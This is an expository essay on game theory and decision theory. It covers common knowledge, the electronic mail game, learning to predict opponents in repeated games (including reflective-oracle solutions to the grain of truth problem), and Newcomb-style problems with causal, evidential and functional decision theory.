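All six actions are rationalizable. Ann's best action is *a* against *z*, *b* against *x* and *c* against *y*. Bob's best action is *x* against *a*, *z* against *c*, and *y* if he thinks Ann will play *b* with probability 0.7 and *c* with probability 0.3. Yet (*b*, *x*) is the only equilibrium in definite actions. In Hu and Kaneko's account, Ann can prove that *b* is a possible decision and that *a* and *c* are not.

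In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one, the equilibria are not interchangeable. The rules allow *a* as the only possible decision for both players, or *b* for both, but they don't allow *a* and *b* to both be possible decisions, because *a* is not a best response to *b*. Nothing in Ann's beliefs favours one solution over the other, so she can neither prove nor refute that *a* is a possible decision, and the same is true of *b*. The theorem also covers the stag hunt, where each hunter has at least one action that she can neither prove nor refute to be a possible decision.

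This resembles Gödel's theorem that arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute, but Hu and Kaneko think the difficulty here arises mainly because each player's payoff depends on the other's decision while each has to decide alone. They add that Ann may not notice the problem. In matching pennies, she can prove that neither side of the coin is a possible decision, which gives her a reason to look for another criterion, such as randomising. In the Battle of the Sexes, she has no such proof and may keep looking for one.

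### A sentence about Ann and Bob

Brandenburger and Keisler found another limit on reasoning about beliefs. They call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all her others, her *assumption*. Their paradox concerns this sentence:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Ann cannot have the belief that the sentence describes, because it leads to a contradiction whether or not she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she shouldn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she should believe that it is wrong.

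A model of beliefs is *complete* if each player can assume anything that could be true of the other and that the players' language can express. The paradox shows that no model is complete if the language includes ordinary first-order logic, with "not", "and", "all" and "some". Brandenburger and Keisler show that every model has a gap at one of six fairly simple statements, including that Bob considers everything possible and that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. This goes further than the counting argument, which only shows that a model can't cover every set of states, because a gap appears even if the language can express only countably many statements.

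The paradox doesn't rule out the universal type space, which limits players' beliefs to well-behaved probability distributions. Brandenburger and Keisler also construct models in which each player can *believe*, though not assume, anything that could be true of the other, and complete models for a language without "not". The paradox therefore doesn't affect the results on rationalizability. It matters more for some stricter solution concepts, whose justification requires a complete model. For example, to justify repeatedly removing actions that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, game theorists have had to restrict what the players can express.

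### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that common knowledge can be a very poor approximation to a large finite number of levels of knowledge, so treating it as one is not a reliable way to avoid infinite hierarchies. In its example, two players exchange messages over an unreliable connection. The argument also works with the payoffs of the stag hunt.

Suppose there is a stag in the forest with probability 1/2, and only Ann can see whether there is. A hunter who goes after a stag gets 0 if there isn't one. If there is a stag, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, but each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer has received and chooses what to hunt.

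1. If Ann sees no stag, she hunts hare.
2. If Bob receives nothing, he thinks there is only about a 1% chance of a stag, so he hunts hare.
3. If Ann sees a stag but receives no confirmation, either her message or Bob's reply got lost. The loss of her own message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because Bob can reply only if it arrives. In that case Bob hunts hare. Ann needs a 75% chance that he will hunt stag, so she hunts hare too.
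4. If Bob receives one message but no answer to his reply, he reasons in the same way about whether his reply got lost, and also hunts hare.

The argument extends to any number of messages. On average, the computers send about 100 when there is a stag. By then Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows, through dozens of levels, that there is a stag, but hare is still the only rationalizable choice. If the stag were common knowledge, hunting it together would be an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger can similarly extend their game with Matt so that the players know each other's conjectures to any finite number of levels but are not in equilibrium.

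According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more players. But it depends on who informs whom. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players. In the stag hunt, suppose a mediator sees the stag and sends each hunter a separate message, with a 1% chance of losing each. A hunter who receives one thinks it 99% likely that the other did too. If each plans to hunt stag on receiving a message, neither has a reason to change her plan, so two messages can be enough for them to coordinate, when even a hundred weren't in Rubinstein's game. This works for any chance of loss up to 25%.

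The players' confidence at each level therefore matters more than the number of levels. With the mediator, when both messages arrive, each hunter is 99% sure that both did, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on at every level. In the original game, whoever sent the last message is always less than 50% sure that it arrived. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) based a notion of approximate common knowledge on this kind of confidence. Approximate common knowledge is often a more realistic requirement than certainty at every level.

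Real people might hunt the stag anyway, because after 20 messages the argument for hunting hare takes about 20 steps, far more than most people took in the guessing-game experiments. Limited reasoning could help both players in this case.

### Where the missing knowledge could come from

For two players, common belief in rationality leads to Nash equilibrium if they also know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that this knowledge could come from statistics about a population. For example, a woman buying a car may know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. They caution against making too much of this example, and the theorem would also require him to know what she expects of him.

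A convention is a more promising source of shared expectations. If everyone knows that people drive on the right, drivers know what others will do and what others expect of them. Given a convention, common knowledge of rationality guarantees an equilibrium. This explains why people keep to a convention, but not how it arose.

Dekel reports that formal models do not support the informal claim that communication before play leads to Nash equilibrium, even with fairly strong assumptions about how people communicate. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so she loses nothing by promising to hunt stag. Her promise is not conclusive evidence of what she will do.

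Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, argues that it is harder for players to work out each other's conjectures by reasoning alone than Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem suggests. He considers the rule each player uses to turn her beliefs into an action, as well as the action itself. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm's best output is 6 minus half of what it expects its rival to produce. If each is certain that the other will produce 4, both produce 4, and they are in equilibrium. But each may think that its rival would produce 4 whatever the rival believed. Both would then be right about the rival's output but wrong about the rule behind it, since each firm's output depends on its beliefs.

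A firm could correct this by allowing for rivals who respond to their beliefs. Its own best output would then depend on what it thinks its rival believes, making its rule more complicated than those its rival has allowed for. Zambrano proves that, in a large class of games, the players cannot all meet three conditions at once: considering a sufficiently varied set of rules, being able in principle to predict the choices those rules produce, and using rational rules themselves. He concludes that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions justify equilibrium only "by accident", unless players consider a sufficiently narrow range of rules.

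Zambrano's result is consistent with the theorem, which describes what players believe at a given moment, not how they came to believe it. The result suggests that players' knowledge of each other's conjectures must come from something other than reasoning about rationality. A shared reflective oracle provides this knowledge by construction, while people would need a convention or some experience of each other's behaviour.

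## Can players learn to predict each other?

Players who can't work out each other's expectations by reasoning might still learn them by playing the same game many times. A player can start with some belief about her opponent's strategy and revise it after every round by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that made the observed actions likely and lowers that of the rest. This is difficult because her opponent is also learning, so his next action depends on what she has done so far.

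### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which this kind of learning succeeds in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat a game forever and see all past actions. Each player discounts the future, so a payoff one round later counts δ times as much, where δ is less than 1. A strategy here gives the probability of each action after every possible history of the game. Before the first round, each player has a prior belief about the others' strategies and chooses a best response to it.

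A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. If every player's prior does, then with probability 1 the players learn to predict each other (learning only the odds when a player randomizes), and their play comes as close as you like to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob always shows heads and a 99% chance that he tosses a fair coin. Each time he shows heads, the odds in favour of "always heads" double. After seven heads in a row, she thinks "always heads" is more likely than not, and after 14 she is 99.4% sure. If she had started at one in a million, she would need about 20 heads to reach even odds, and if she had started at zero, no number of heads would persuade her.

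The players may remain wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that the conclusion still holds, because some equilibrium leads to nearly the same play and fits the players' mistaken beliefs about what would follow those moves.

### Strategies that never forgive

Kalai and Lehrer use a repeated prisoner's dilemma as their example. Let *g*ₙ be the strategy that cooperates until *n* rounds have passed or the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. So *g*₀ always defects, and *g*_∞ never defects first. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which.

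Once either of them has defected, Bob will defect in every later round, so Ann's best response is to do the same. She only has to decide how long to cooperate if nobody has defected yet. Whatever her prior, the answer is some number of rounds or "forever", so one of the *g*ₙ is a best response. The same is true of Bob. So if both priors give positive probability to every *g*ₙ, both contain a grain of truth.

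When Ann stops cooperating depends on her beliefs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, waiting one more round before defecting lowers her payoff by 1 now but raises it by 2 in the next round if Bob is still cooperating. Waiting is worthwhile if the probability that he cooperates in both rounds is above 1/(2δ), or about 0.56 when δ is 0.9. Leike and colleagues note that two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

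They also point out that the example fails if the class includes tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last action. Suppose δ is 0.9 and Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be using *g*₀ or tit for tat, apart from a tiny probability for the other strategies. If she defects in the first round, she gains 1 against *g*₀. Against tit for tat she gains 1 and then loses 2 a round later, a net loss of 0.8 after discounting. On average she gains 0.1, so she defects. If Bob cooperated in that round, he is almost certainly using tit for tat, and she does best to cooperate from then on. Her plan is neither tit for tat nor any *g*ₙ, so Bob's prior may assign it zero probability.

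The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies such that a player whose prior gives every strategy in the class positive probability has a best response inside the class. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium would work, but would leave the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for any prior to give each strategy positive probability. Every forecasting method fails in every round against some opponent who acts contrary to its forecasts, as Scriven's chooser would.

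### Nachbar's conflict between predicting and optimising

A natural hope is that players will learn to predict each other if they are cautious, in the sense that they rule out very little in advance. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that caution is not enough. He considered a set of "conventional" strategies for each player and asked for two things. Whenever both players use conventional strategies, each should learn to predict the other, and each player should have a best response that is conventional. He proved that in many games no prior achieves both if the sets are *neutral*, which means that they meet these conditions:

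- They don't depend on the payoffs.
- They treat both players alike, and renaming the actions makes no difference.
- If they include a strategy, they include trivial variants of it, such as one that shows tails wherever the original shows heads.
- Giving a player more actions doesn't remove any strategies from her set.
- For every strategy that randomises, they include a definite strategy (one that never randomises) that always takes an action the original might have taken.

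The usual limits on complexity produce neutral sets, such as the set of all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or the set of all strategies that a computer program can carry out.

In repeated matching pennies, where Ann wants the coins to match, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any definite strategy in Ann's set. Because the sets are neutral, Bob's set includes a strategy that works out what hers will show and shows the other side. Against it, she loses every round.
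2. If Ann can learn to predict every strategy in Bob's set, she will eventually foresee these losses. Tossing a coin would win half the time, so continuing with her strategy is not a best response.
3. No definite strategy in her set is therefore a best response to her prior.
4. A strategy that randomises can be a best response only if the actions it chooses between are equally good. Any definite strategy that always takes one of those actions is then a best response too. Her set includes such a strategy, which contradicts step 3.

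In matching pennies and the Battle of the Sexes, the theorem holds no matter how patient the players are. In the stag hunt, it holds if they are impatient enough. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better in each round whatever the other player does, so it doesn't conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's example.

Nachbar illustrates the problem with three strategies: tossing a fair coin, always showing heads and always showing tails. Suppose both players give all three positive probability. After the first round, Ann's best strategy is to keep showing whatever Bob showed in that round, and Bob's is to keep showing the opposite of what Ann showed. If she started with heads and he started with tails, both show tails from then on and Ann wins every time. She correctly concludes that Bob always shows tails. But Bob has seen Ann show heads and then tails, which rules out both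 "always heads" and "always tails", so he is certain that she is tossing a fair coin. Both sides are equally good against a fair coin, so he sees no reason to change, even after losing a million rounds.

A larger set would let Bob notice the pattern, but it would also make the best responses more complicated. Nachbar shows that if a player's prior covers every strategy a program can carry out, no program can carry out her best response or come close to it. To revise such a prior correctly, a program would need a complete list of the programs that produce a working strategy, and no program can generate that list. The result also holds for programs that toss coins if the players are impatient, and in matching pennies at any level of patience.

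Players who begin in a Nash equilibrium both optimise and predict correctly. Nachbar argued that caution alone can't produce the priors that make this possible, so players need some coordination before the first round. He did not claim that learning must fail, or even that it is likely to.

His theorem also does not imply that play looks chaotic from outside. In *fictitious play*, an old model of learning, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as he has in the past, and best-responds to that. In matching pennies, the frequencies of both players' actions approach one half, as in equilibrium, even though typically neither player randomises. But in some larger games, play follows cycles that are obvious to an observer and that the players never detect.

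### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's result depends on which strategies the players' priors cover. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves a result that holds for every prior and every method of learning from past actions, in games where players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

They describe a game of matching pennies in which the players compete for ice cream, milkshakes, Coke and chips instead of money, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. In a simpler version, Bob wants a mismatch and gets 1 + *a* for winning with tails and 1 + *b* for winning with heads, where *a* and *b* are small random amounts that only he knows. If he cares only about the current round and expects Ann to show heads with probability *p*, tails is worth *p*(1 + *a*) to him and heads is worth (1 − *p*)(1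 + *b*). He is willing to randomise only if these are exactly equal, which means *p* = (1 + *b*)/(2 + *a* + *b*).

Bob bases his forecast on past play. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so he has at most about a million possible forecasts. The value of *p* he needs comes from a continuous range, so the probability that it equals any of those forecasts is 0. The same is true after any number of rounds, so Bob always chooses a definite side, and so does Ann. If both predicted well, each would be nearly certain which side the other was about to show, and one of them would switch. At least one of them must therefore be predicting badly in every round. James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 to show that such players can't learn a mixed equilibrium.

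Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future, under these assumptions:

- There are two players, and one's gain is the other's loss, apart from the small random amounts.
- Every equilibrium of the single game gives every action positive probability.
- The random amounts are independent draws from a continuous distribution that everyone knows. They are fixed before play begins, and each player sees only her own.
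- The players optimise exactly, with any discount factors below 1.
- Their forecasts depend only on the actions they have seen.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 some player never learns to predict, and play doesn't settle close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Patient players make the proof harder because they can follow long conditional plans. Suppose both learned to predict each other. Eventually their forecasts would be nearly right for many rounds ahead. Since they are competing for the same payoff, neither could then expect to do much better than break even. If Ann were nearly certain to show heads in one of those rounds, Bob would foresee it and do much better than break even. She must therefore randomise in every round of a long stretch, and for the same reason so must he. But Ann can randomise throughout the stretch only if she is indifferent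 between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them, and the set of payoffs that makes her indifferent has probability 0.

For patient players, the theorem shows that errors persist, but not that they occur in every round. Accordingly, the published abstract describes forecasts as substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". The result also depends on exact optimisation. The proof does not cover a player who accepts a tiny loss, because she can randomise when two actions are nearly equal. Nachbar's theorem is harder to avoid in this way, since his result about programs also covers approximate best responses.

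### A class with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues proposed a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016, based on a reflective oracle, the device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later found that it had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It suggested that reflective oracles could meet their conditions, but it neither constructed the necessary class of strategies nor proved the claim. It also stated, wrongly, that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies the missing construction:

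1. *The class.* Fix one reflective oracle for all players. The class contains every strategy that a program can carry out by tossing coins and consulting this oracle, including every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out.
2. *The list.* Some programs run forever without choosing an action, and no program can weed them all out, which is the obstacle Nachbar described. The oracle removes it by assigning any missing probability to the available actions. Every program then yields a strategy, so one can list the whole class by listing all programs.
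3. *The mixture.* Give every strategy on the list a positive weight and combine them into a single mixture. With the oracle's help, a program can carry out this mixture, so it belongs to the class.
4. *The best response.* A player who expects the others to follow the mixture can choose between actions by querying the oracle, as in a single game, so her best response is in the class as well.

The mixture *dominates* the class. If a strategy has weight 1/1,000, the mixture gives every sequence of actions, however long, at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the strategy gives it. A player who uses the mixture as her prior therefore has a grain of truth against every opponent in the class, including one who best-responds to the same mixture.

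Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. In any computable repeated game that the players know, and for any ε above 0, play eventually stays, with probability 1, within ε of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies with very impatient players, both end up showing heads about half the time, and the randomness again comes from the oracle's answers.

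### Learning in unknown games

Players who don't know the rules of the game face another difficulty, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues point out that in some games a single wrong action can cause a permanent loss. A player who thinks an action is probably a trap may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. She is acting optimally given her beliefs, but she may do much worse forever than someone who knew the game.

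Their solution is *Thompson sampling*, which William R. Thompson published in 1933. The player considers many possible environments, each consisting of a game and the behaviour of everyone else in it. She draws one at random according to her current beliefs and, for a while, acts in the way that would be best in that environment. Then she revises her beliefs and draws again. She sometimes tries actions that she thinks are probably bad, because she has drawn an environment in which they are good.

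She follows each draw until the total discount weight of the remaining rounds has fallen to a chosen fraction of what it was when she made the draw. With a discount factor of 0.9, that takes seven rounds if the fraction is 1/2 and 44 if it is 1/100. The fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so she follows each draw for longer and longer.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players do this with a suitable prior over the environments that programs with the shared oracle can produce, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist. The strategies are limit-computable, as some reflective oracles are.

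This result is more general than the one for known games, but weaker in two ways. First, Thompson sampling is not a best response to the player's own beliefs, so these players are not the rational learners of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Second, this result compares a player's strategy with the best she could do from her present position, so a player who fell into a trap while exploring still counts as having learned to play well if she now plays as well as she can from there.

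### Why the impossibility results don't apply

Wyeth and colleagues restate Nachbar's result and his later work as a conflict between four conditions. The conditions are that players learn to predict each other, that the class of strategies includes simple variants of its members, that each player always has a nearly best response in the class, and that for every randomising strategy the class contains a suitable deterministic one. All but the last hold for their own class.

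The proof is a diagonal argument. In round *t* of matching pennies, the diagonal strategy queries the oracle to find which side program number *t* on the list is likelier to show at that point, then shows the other side. Any definite strategy in the class belongs to some program on the list. If it belongs to program number 50, the two strategies show different sides in round 50. So no definite strategy in the class always takes an action that the diagonal strategy might take.

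Nachbar had defended the condition by arguing that a randomising strategy is more complicated than a deterministic one that replaces every coin toss with a fixed result, such as heads. That is true of programs that toss their own coins, because they can detect when they are about to toss one. With a reflective oracle, randomness arises when two actions are exactly equally good, and a program can't in general detect an exact tie. Letting the oracle break ties at random is therefore easier than breaking them all in favour of heads. The first three steps of Nachbar's argument still hold in matching pennies, so every best response in this class has to randomise.

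Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions for some payoffs, provided those payoffs have a total probability of 0. The computable payoffs in the oracle construction meet this condition under a continuous distribution, because there are only as many computable numbers as whole numbers. Exact ties are also no longer a coincidence. The mixture includes programs that sometimes fail to halt, and Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities to make heads and tails exactly equally likely.

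The two theorems are therefore compatible, but the answer for players whose payoffs could be any real number is the opposite of the answer for players whose payoffs are computable. Every measurement has limited precision, so none could show which description fits real people. Both descriptions are idealisations, and a theory of learning that depends on the choice between them is less robust than one would like.

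### What the shared oracle assumes

By Nachbar's test, the construction assumes some coordination between players instead of explaining how they achieve it. The test is whether a theory needs a class that is not neutral. The construction's class is not neutral, and the construction depends on the oracle that the players share.

The oracle alone doesn't let Ann predict what Bob will do, however, because she doesn't know which program he is using and has to learn this from his actions. If he uses an ordinary program, he doesn't need an oracle, and her prior still covers his strategy. Sharing an oracle matters when Bob is also best-responding to a mixture, because his actions then depend on how his oracle breaks ties and treats programs that never halt. If Ann has a different oracle, there may be no program that uses her oracle to carry out his strategy, and her prior may then give it a probability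 of 0.

The result explains how players learn which of countless strategies they are facing. But it assumes that each player's beliefs already cover the way the other responds to beliefs, which is the hardest part of the grain of truth problem. This assumption may be reasonable for players who share a design or a source of answers, but it leaves much of the original question open for strangers.

A proof that players with different oracles also learn to predict each other would show that the assumption of a shared oracle is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues raise the related question of which strategies belong to the class for every choice of oracle. Every computable strategy does, but they don't know whether any others do. If none do, Nachbar's theorem suggests that this construction needs a shared oracle in games like matching pennies, because a best response there to a prior that covers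 every computable strategy is not itself computable, so whether it belongs to the class would depend on the oracle. They also leave open how central reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem. A solution that players could reach separately, without a common device, would be much stronger evidence that experience can replace prior agreement.

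## When one's own choice is evidence about the other's

Agents built from reflective oracles defect even against an exact copy, because they hold the copy's choice fixed while comparing their own actions. But if Ann learns that she is about to cooperate, that is evidence about what her copy will do. If she takes this evidence into account, her prediction of the copy's choice changes with each action she considers, and this changes which outcomes are fixed points.

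### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use an old story to show how a choice can undermine itself. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham told a version of the story in his 1934 play *Sheppey*, according to *Death in Damascus*, a web page about the passage.

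In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death follows an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in. He knows this, so he takes being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

Suppose he values survival at 1 and death at 0 and is sure the prediction is right. If he is about to leave for Aleppo, he concludes that Death is waiting there and that Damascus is safe. But if he decides to stay, he concludes that Death is coming to Damascus. He is like the mismatcher in matching pennies, except that his opponent made his choice weeks ago.

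Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such choices in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the assumption that one has decided on it. Neither choice of city is ratifiable. The test resembles the definition of a Nash equilibrium, because under both a choice must remain best even when it is foreseen.

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treated deliberation as an agent's repeated revision of the probabilities of his own actions. The agent works out which action currently looks better, shifts some probability towards it, updates his prediction and calculates again. One possible rule for this shift is the function from Nash's second existence proof, which adds to each action's probability the gain from switching to it and then rescales.

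Suppose the man starts out 90% likely to go to Aleppo, and so 90% sure that the book names Aleppo. Aleppo is worth 0.1 to him, Damascus 0.9 and his current mixture 0.18. Switching to Damascus would gain him 0.72, so the rule lowers the probability of Aleppo to 0.9/1.72, or about 0.52. The next round lowers it to 0.51, and further rounds bring it closer to 1/2. At 1/2 both cities look equally good, so he has no reason to revise further. If he instead moved all his probability to the better-looking city each time, he would switch back and forth forever.

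Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) argued that deliberation about the effects of one's actions should end in this kind of equilibrium. In Joyce's view, a man who has taken account of all the evidence his own inclinations provide may pick either city.

In equilibrium, the man values each city at 0.5, as if he had an even chance of survival, although he is sure that he will die wherever he goes. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) turns this into an objection. Suppose a merchant sells, for 0.1, a coin whose toss nobody could have predicted. Letting the coin choose the city would save the man half the time, so it is worth 0.4 after the price. But he already values each city at 0.5, so he refuses the coin and dies. He can reply that Death's location is already settled and that, given his uncertainty about it, the coin does no more for him than choosing a city himself, which is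 free. This is true, but people who reason his way still die far more often than those who buy the coin.

The result looks stranger if going to Aleppo requires a camel that costs 0.1. If the man thinks the book names Aleppo with probability *q*, Damascus is worth *q* and Aleppo is worth 1 − *q* − 0.1. These are equal when *q* is 0.45, so he ends up 45% likely to pay for the camel, even though he will die in Aleppo if he goes there. If he treated his choice as evidence, he would expect 0 from Damascus and −0.1 from Aleppo, and would stay. But staying is not ratifiable unless the camel costs at least as much as his life is worth to him.

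### Levi's objection

All of this gives the man probabilities for his own actions while he is still choosing. Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have them, a view often summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of Levi's arguments is that bets can't measure Ann's probabilities for her own choices, though we usually measure someone's probabilities by the bets she would accept. If Ann accepts a bet that she will hunt stag, she gains a reason to hunt stag and can make herself win, so the odds don't measure a belief she already had. Another argument is that if Ann is sure she will choose rationally, she is certain not to take any option she judges inferior. Levi held that an option one is certain not to take is no longer a real option, so Ann would have no inferior options to reject, and the advice to choose the best one would be empty.

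Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended self-prediction in 2002. The betting argument shows that a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure, but Ann may have had a belief before anyone offered the bet. On the other argument, an agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way can give every option some probability until the process ends, so she still has inferior options to reject. These replies seem adequate for an undecided deliberator, but they are weaker for one who is already certain what she will do.

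Levi did not extend the objection to other people's choices. In *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Levi (1998) takes up Kadane and Larkey's claim that a player's probabilities for the others' moves are an empirical matter.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

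Let *m* be the agent's probability that the million is there. If she holds *m* fixed, one box is worth 1,000,000*m* and both are worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so she should take both. If she treats her choice as evidence and thinks the predictor is right with probability *r*, one box is worth 1,000,000*r* and both are worth 1,000,000(1 − *r*) + 1,000, so she should take one box if *r* is above 0.5005.

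David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The copy's cooperation corresponds to the million, and the gain from defecting corresponds to the thousand. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the copy makes the same choice as Ann with probability *r*. If she treats her choice as evidence about the copy's, she expects 2*r* from cooperating and 3 − 2*r* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 3/4. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, and nobody has to make a prediction in advance.

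Under causal decision theory, which Lewis, Gibbard and Harper defended, Ann should defect because nothing she does now can affect the copy. Its defenders accept that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer. Gibbard and Harper reply that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, but that getting rich doesn't make them rational.

According to *evidential decision theory*, Ann should choose the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. If she learned that she was cooperating, she would expect her copy to be cooperating too. A causal theorist compares both actions while holding the copy's behaviour fixed, and so gives weight to outcomes where the two act differently, which Ann is nearly sure will not happen.

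A standard objection to evidential decision theory is that it seems to advise anxious people against seeing a therapist, because people who see one are more likely to be anxious, even though skipping an appointment doesn't reduce anxiety. An evidential theorist can reply that a patient who already knows how anxious she feels learns nothing more about her anxiety from keeping her appointment. Ellery Eells (1982) argued that such self-knowledge also removes the evidence in Newcomb's problem. If he is right, evidential theory recommends taking both boxes, so those who want to take only one may not be able to use this reply.

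*Functional decision theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2018) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Ann and her copy compute the same function, so she should ask which output would have the best results wherever someone computes it. The copy then cooperates if she does, much as two working calculators agree on a sum. A patient's anxiety doesn't depend on the function, so the patient keeps her appointment. But a function has only one output for a given input, so to compare two outputs, Ann has to consider what would be true if mathematics were different. The theory has no generally accepted account of this.

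| Problem | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus, with a camel to pay for | stay with probability 0.55 (Skyrms's equilibrium) | stay | stay |
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Seeing a helpful therapist | go | go, if one already knows how anxious one is | go |

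*The evidential column assumes that Eells is wrong about Newcomb's problem.*

### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) defines an equilibrium for players who treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. He had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because it seemed to require each player's action to cause the other's. He returned to it because he thought a theory on which rational players must always defect refutes itself.

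A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution *p* over pairs of actions, one for Ann and one for Bob. Ann's conditional expected payoff from an action *a* is the sum of *p*(*b*|*a*)*u*(*a*, *b*) over all Bob's actions *b*, where *p*(*b*|*a*) is the probability that Bob plays *b* given that Ann plays *a*, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is Ann's payoff. In equilibrium, every action that Ann takes with positive probability must maximize her conditional expected payoff, and the same must hold for Bob.

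Correlated equilibria, like dependency equilibria, allow the players' actions to depend on each other, but the two differ in how a player evaluates switching to another action. Suppose a mediator tells Ann to cooperate and she considers defecting. The test for a correlated equilibrium keeps the prediction of Bob's action that goes with her cooperating, while the test for a dependency equilibrium uses the one that goes with her defecting. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) draws the same contrast between dependency equilibria and Bayesian Nash equilibria, which extend Nash equilibria to players with private information.

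The definition so far fails when an action has probability 0, because *p*(*b*|*a*) is then undefined. Spohn therefore uses a limit. He requires a series of distributions *p*¹, *p*², *p*³ and so on that approaches *p*, with every pair of actions having positive probability in each. For every action *a* to which *p* gives positive probability, and every alternative *a*′, the series must satisfy

lim Σ_b *p*ʳ(*b*|*a*)*u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ lim Σ_b *p*ʳ(*b*|*a*′)*u*(*a*′, *b*),

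and Bob's actions must satisfy the matching condition.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. For each whole number *r* from 3 upwards, let *p*ʳ assign probability 1/*r* to mutual defection, 1/*r*² to each pair in which only one player defects, and the rest to mutual cooperation. The probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is 1/(*r* + 1), so her expected payoff from defecting is 1 + 2/(*r* + 1). When *r* is 100, she expects about 1.02 from defecting and almost exactly 2 from cooperating. In the limit, defecting gives her 1 and cooperating gives her 2, so cooperating is best.

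Many other distributions qualify too. For any *x* from 0 to 1, this is a dependency equilibrium:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
| Ann defects | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with probability *x*. Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 given that Ann cooperates, and *x*/2 given that she defects. Either action therefore gives Ann an expected payoff of 1 + *x*, which can be anything from 1 to 2. A second family treats the players unequally. In one of its equilibria, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and defection by Ann alone each have probability 1/3. Ann then expects 2 from either action, and Bob expects 1.

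In matching pennies, the matcher may win with any probability from 0 to 1. If the players always match, the mismatcher expects to lose whichever side she shows, so she has no reason to change. The man in Damascus is in the same position if he treats his choice as evidence.

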